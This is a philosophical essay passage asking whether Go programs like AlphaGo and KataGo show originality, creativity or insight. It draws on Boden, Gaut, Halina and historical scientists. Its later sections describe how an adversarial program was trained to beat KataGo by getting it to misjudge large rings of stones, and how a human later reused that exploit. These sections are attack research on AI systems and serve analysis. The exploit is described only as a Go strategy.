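It is also unclear whether the programs have reasons for their new moves. Professionals explained the early invasion afterwards by pointing to gaps in Black's wall, but the networks may or may not be responding to those gaps. The best evidence again comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues shifted the activations towards patterns for known strategic themes, such as making use of a vacant square. AlphaZero's network then solved more of the puzzles on those themes, so the patterns influence its moves. That test used themes that people had already named, and nobody appears to have run a similar one on a new corner sequence in Go.

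## Can a program with a missing concept have original insight?

Go programs found openings that professionals now copy, yet KataGo loses large rings of stones that an amateur would save. A critic can argue that a program that gets something so basic wrong stumbled on those openings without any insight into them. A new move can be original, and even creative, without any insight behind it, though people often use "original", "creative" and "insightful" almost interchangeably.

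### Originality, creativity and insight

An idea is original if whoever has it did not copy it, even if someone else had it first. Newton and Leibniz were both original in inventing calculus because neither took it from the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if it is new to everybody.

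AlphaGo Master made early corner invasions popular in 2017, before KataGo existed. KataGo's early invasions can still be original, because it learned from its own games and not from AlphaGo's, except for the complicated openings that Wu added to its training by hand.

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She includes value because even a random string of letters is usually new. She also distinguishes three ways of being creative: combining familiar ideas, as in a mermaid; exploring possibilities that a field's rules already allow; and transforming those rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms. The early invasion counts as creative by Boden's definition, since it was new, surprised professionals, and wins games.

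Other philosophers think it also matters how an idea came about. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints in a studio, and the spill happens to make a new, surprising and valuable picture. That person wasn't creative. Gaut requires what he calls flair, meaning that creators act with a purpose, understand their field, judge when its rules apply, and evaluate the work as they go. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, require only that the idea be the non-accidental result of someone's agency. One of their reasons is that "creative" is a term of praise, and nobody deserves praise for something they aren't responsible for.

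If creativity requires a responsible agent, KataGo isn't creative, and wouldn't be even if nobody could beat it. The exploits therefore add nothing to this objection, or to Searle's. They do bear on Gaut's stricter account, because the flair it requires includes understanding.

Paul and Stokes also argue from the way people defend their judgements. Someone who calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative and is asked why will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor. The argument is less convincing for Go, because players called AlphaGo's moves creative after looking at the board, and most of them knew little about how the program chose its moves.

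Insight also requires a grasp of why the idea works. Psychologists John Kounios and Mark Beeman define it as a sudden comprehension in which a person reorganises their view of a situation and reaches an interpretation that wasn't obvious. In a classic test, people get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the lit candle to a wall. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, which requires seeing the box as something other than a container. Suddenness describes how the solution feels, so it doesn't help much in judging a program, but the change of interpretation may show in the program's behaviour.

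Insight and originality can occur without each other. A student who watches a teacher play the early corner invasion and sees why it works has an insight that isn't original. A beginner who invades the corner on a whim, never having seen it done, makes an original move without insight. Someone who calls the programs' openings original insights is claiming that they show both.

### Halina's comparison with animals

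In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina tests AlphaGo against the standards psychologists use for animals. She uses "creativity" and "insight" interchangeably, but the standards concern how a solution comes about, so they fit insight better.

In one such test, a raven finds food hanging from its perch on a long string. It can't get the food with a single pull, so it has to pull up a length of string, step on it, and repeat. Some ravens do this on their first try, which suggests that they worked out the sequence before acting. Researchers look for two capacities behind such successes. One is simulating actions mentally before carrying them out. The other is a general understanding of how things behave, such as knowing that a stiff object can support weight, which lets an animal use familiar things in new ways.

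Halina credits AlphaGo with the first capacity because its search tries out moves on an internal board and sometimes explores moves that its policy network rates as unlikely. She argues that it lacks the second because its input fits only a 19 by 19 board under one set of rules. Human players can adapt to Tibetan Go, in which a player who holds all four corner points gets a bonus, but AlphaGo cannot take the bonus into account.

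KataGo is somewhat more flexible than the program Halina describes. It takes the scoring rules as input and plays on boards of several sizes, because it was trained on different rules and sizes. It would probably still need retraining for Tibetan Go, so her point still holds.

Halina wrote before anyone had published the ring attack, which exposes a narrower kind of failure than the one she had in mind. AlphaGo's model of the game is wrong for Tibetan Go because the rules are different, but KataGo loses rings under the same rules it trained on. The attack also affects the ability to imagine future positions, which Halina grants. KataGo's search generates those positions, but its network evaluates them, and it rates a doomed ring as safe. The program can plan a sequence of moves and still misjudge one type of position.

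She nevertheless concludes that AlphaGo may have shown Boden's most radical kind of creativity, because it transformed the way people think about Go. For example, it played on the second line despite the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat". Her argument describes the effect on professional players well, but it is weaker as an account of what happened in the program. In Boden's sense, a creator transforms a way of thinking only by changing a constraint it was working under. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games and may have absorbed conventions like this one, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so the proverb was never a constraint it could change.

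### What the argument from the exploits needs

The argument against insight starts from the claim that KataGo does not understand Go and concludes that it has no grasp of why its new moves work. The exploits support something narrower, that KataGo misjudged large rings in danger of capture, at least until May 2024. To deny KataGo an insight into a particular strategy on that evidence, the critic has to show that the strategy depends on rings:

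1. An insight into a strategy requires some grasp of why the strategy is good.
2. Grasping why this strategy is good requires judging large rings correctly.
3. KataGo does not judge large rings correctly.
4. So KataGo has no insight into this strategy.

The second premise is true of some strategies. Suppose KataGo recommended surrounding a small enemy group with a huge ring and then ignoring it for fifty moves. The recommendation would depend on the ring's safety, which KataGo misjudges, so it would not be an insight even if it happened to win the game. For other strategies, the critic has to show that they also depend on judgments about rings.

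In 2002, at Oxford, a crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like insight. But Betty sometimes bent a tool and then used the unbent end, and researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have been following an inherited routine. Both findings weakened the case for insight because they were about hooks. Being bad at opening boxes would not have cast doubt on her understanding of hooks.

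### An opening with no ring in it

The early corner invasion is a good test. Seeing why it works requires the concept of a group, because a player has to judge whether the invader's corner group can live and how far the gaps in the opponent's wall weaken it. But no large ring is involved, since the wall is a line of stones with two ends, and KataGo judges such groups well.

The second-line crawl, which Halina also mentions, involves rings even less. One player pushes along the second line while the other builds strength above. The crawling stones form a long chain with two ends, and if Wu is right about how the network adds up liberties, it counts the liberties of such a chain correctly.

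The ring weakness could still affect KataGo's openings indirectly. KataGo learned which openings are good partly from the results of its own games, and it misjudged rings in some of those games. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. Even if the misjudgement reversed the results of all those games in favour of the same side, an opening's average winning rate would shift by at most 0.1 percentage points. The improvement that Shin and colleagues measured in professionals' familiar moves after 2016 was about six times as large. The effect could be larger only for an opening that produced rings far more often than others, and there is no sign that the early invasion does.

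So the argument from the exploits fails for this opening. But showing that KataGo has an insight into the early invasion requires evidence that it responds to the reasons that make the move good. Researchers could look for this by changing those reasons one at a time. Filling the gaps in the wall before the invasion should weaken KataGo's preference for invading, and adding a few of the invader's stones nearby, so that the wall is worth less, should strengthen it. If the preference stayed the same, KataGo would be invading out of habit. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

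### Does a blind spot cancel the credit?

Some critics will not accept that the openings can be judged separately. They can point out that the same training process produced both the openings and the misjudgment of rings, and that nothing in KataGo's output distinguishes the two. KataGo is as confident that a dying ring is safe as it is about positions it judges correctly, whereas a person with an insight usually has some idea of where it stops applying. On this view, a process that produces good and bad ideas with equal confidence is closer to Gaut's spilled paint than to a thinker, and the credit belongs to the professionals who sorted the good ideas from the bad.

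This objection has some force if creators must evaluate their own work, as Gaut requires, because KataGo can't detect that it is wrong about rings. The comparison with spilled paint is weaker. Someone who knocked over the paints again would almost certainly make a mess, but KataGo's openings keep succeeding against the strongest opponents available. KataGo is unreliable in one known area, but its success in the opening is too consistent to be luck.

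Many people have had scientific insights while being badly wrong about their own subject. In 1596 Johannes Kepler argued that the planets' distances from the Sun follow from five regular solids nested inside one another. This is false, but he never gave it up. In 1609 he published his discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Nobody denies him that insight because of his theory of the solids, which has nothing to do with the shape of an orbit.

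Sadi Carnot is a harder case, because his mistake was part of his explanation. In his 1824 work on the limits of steam engines, he treated heat as a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. He concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. There is no such fluid, and an engine turns some of the heat into work. Physicists still credit Carnot with the result, because he had found what the work depends on.

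The cases of Kepler and Carnot support the view that insight is local. If a false belief about heat doesn't cancel an insight about heat engines, a false belief about rings shouldn't cancel one about corners. But Carnot wrote down his reasoning, so in 1850 Rudolf Clausius could keep the result and replace the faulty part. KataGo produces moves and estimates without reasons, so anyone who credits it with a local insight has to show by experiment what it grasped. The comparison removes an objection to crediting KataGo but isn't evidence that it deserves the credit.

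A third view divides the credit for an original move among the program's parts. One example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The search explored it anyway and found that it was good, using a value network that had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself and rated the resulting positions as favourable. None of these parts would have found the move alone, so the credit belongs to all of them.

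The insight might also belong to the program's developers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and one can say the same of a Go program, since its makers wrote all its code. But DeepMind's developers didn't plan move 37, which some commentators at first took for a mistake. The developers deserve credit for building a program that could find such moves, which is a different achievement from finding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly answers Lovelace with Halina's remark that such programs don't act only on rules that engineers wrote by hand.

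In *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint about generative AI, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) offer a theory that suits this third view. They reject the idea that creativity requires conscious, intentional agency. They treat it as an ability that depends on how a system is organised, so that the system could also produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances. Nobody can observe this organisation directly, so calling someone creative is always an inference. Evidence of intention supports that inference, but other evidence can too.

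Part of their case is that people increasingly call AI creative. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in books and found a sharp rise from about 2017, though they concede that some writers who use the phrase may deny that AI is creative. A phrase count is poor evidence of what creativity is, but their theory doesn't depend on it.

On this theory, how much credit KataGo deserves depends on how widely it would go on producing good ideas if the circumstances changed. The exploits sharply reduce that credit for positions with large rings and hardly reduce it for openings. Judging the program by type of position fits the evidence better than a single verdict on the whole. However, the theory concerns creativity, and a system could be able to produce good ideas without any grasp of why they are good. Credit for insight therefore still depends on the kind of test described above for the early invasion.

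### How the adversary came to use rings

The adversary is the hardest case for all of these views. It found a way to beat superhuman programs that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing against KataGo since 2019. Yet it plays Go so badly that novices beat it. If a serious gap in understanding rules out insight, it should rule it out for the adversary before any other program.

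The adversary's strategy is surprising, and it is original, since the program started from random weights and trained only on its own moves. Its value is less obvious, because the adversary plays terrible Go. Gaut says a new torture device can be creative because it is good of its kind, even though it isn't good. Similarly, the ring attack is bad Go but very good as a way to beat KataGo.

To see how the strategy developed, Pelrine studied games from every stage of the adversary's training. About every 10% of the way through its 545 million steps, the team sampled five games against each of four opponents: an early KataGo network, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the strongest network of 2022 with and without search.

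At first the adversary regularly beat only the early network. It won by capturing groups that KataGo had misjudged, usually just after the mistake, and Pelrine could find no consistent plan in the games. The early network seems to have had trouble with liberties in many kinds of position, which gave the adversary many mistakes to exploit.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was using the earlier method of surrounding one very large group with stones that KataGo could have captured. This method beat the stronger networks when they didn't search, but it began to fail against the early network, even though that network was probably no better at recognizing the trap. The adversary had to give up most of the board to set the trap, and the early network, far ahead, kept making unnecessary captures that happened to save the large group.

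From about 270 million training steps on, most of the large groups were rings. The adversary now easily beat networks that didn't search, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Pelrine suspects its traps were too short. In the successful attacks against KataGo at 4,096 visits, there were at least three moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture. Many of the adversary's traps closed sooner than that, often because it was still leaving stones for KataGo to capture, as its earlier plan had required. Late in training it built rings that took longer to capture, and then it began to beat opponents that searched.

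The adversary's progress looks more like evolution than a flash of insight. It moved in steps from exploiting many small misjudgements to exploiting one large kind, and then to the version of it that search was slowest to detect. Each step survived because it won more games. Psychologists who study animals would rule out insight, since they define it as reaching a solution without trial and error.

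That argument is hasty because it concerns only how the adversary learned. A person can discover something by trial and error and understand it later. Similarly, the fully trained adversary may understand its strategy in a way it did not when it first captured a ring.

### Does the adversary know why it wins?

There is some evidence that the adversary knows why its trap works. In the game that Pelrine annotated, it placed the stones for the trap at move 20, and KataGo's decisive mistake came at move 189. A search of 600 visits can't look that far ahead, so the adversary's network must have learned that such stones are useful later. Wang and colleagues also compared the two programs' estimates of their own chances of winning. KataGo's stayed near certainty and then collapsed, while the adversary's changed much more slowly and was less confident throughout. The adversary was apparently better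 at tracking how the game was going, although a network that has seen the results of a million such games could do this without knowing what makes a ring vulnerable.

There is also evidence against the adversary having insight. In four of the ten lost games that Pelrine examined, the adversary could have captured the ring and didn't. Sometimes this was because it wrongly assumed KataGo would not look ahead, and so expected to be able to capture the ring later. But Pelrine also suggests that the adversary may misjudge rings itself, or may be too weak at Go. If it does misjudge them, it lacks the concept its strategy depends on, and the argument against insight applies in full.

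The minimal pairs that exposed KataGo's weakness could help to settle whether an adversary has grasped it. KataGo goes wrong when a ring closes and recovers when one stone breaks it. An adversary that had grasped this should rate its chances against KataGo higher when the ring is closed than when it is broken, even though the rest of the position is the same. If its estimate did not change, it would probably be responding to the general look of the positions it has won from.

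Losing to novices is not a good reason to deny the adversary an insight, because it could have an insight into KataGo without having any into Go. Its ignorance of openings, territory and ordinary fights has little to do with why the ring attack beats KataGo. Anyone who still credits KataGo for its openings, despite its losses to that attack, has to treat the adversary the same way.

### The designers and the expert

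The designers' idea was general. Michael Dennis inspired the project by composing a position that KataGo misjudged. Tony Wang invented the form of search that draws on KataGo's own move probabilities, Adam Gleave suggested training against gradually stronger opponents, and Nora Belrose wrote the ban on passing that ended the first attack and forced a new one. None of this specified a ring of stones. The designers were in a position similar to that of a chemist who tests thousands of compounds on a bacterium and finds one that kills it. She deserves credit for the discovery because she designed the test, but she may not yet know why the compound works.

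Pelrine's contribution is closest to the psychologists' definition of insight. The four stones the adversary placed at move 20 were dead by ordinary standards. Pelrine saw them as the centre of a ring that KataGo had yet to build, which is the same kind of change as seeing the tack box as a shelf. He then used the idea in positions the adversary had never reached, against programs it had not trained on, and in games where his opponent started nine stones ahead. The adversary's own play carried over only weakly to other programs.

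Pelrine understood the strategy but did not originate it, since he learned it from the adversary's games. His originality lay in working out a general plan from those games. The adversary originated the attack, but it is doubtful whether it understood what it was doing. "Original insight" therefore describes what the adversary, its designers and Pelrine achieved together better than it describes what any one of them achieved alone.

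Credit for explaining why KataGo misjudges rings is separate from credit for finding how to beat it. Wu's explanation, that the network counts the same liberties or eyes more than once, came from his knowledge of how such networks work. The adversary could not have reached this explanation because it had no access to KataGo's weights. Even if Wu's explanation turns out to be wrong, Pelrine will still know how to win, just as Carnot knew what limits an engine's efficiency without knowing what heat is.
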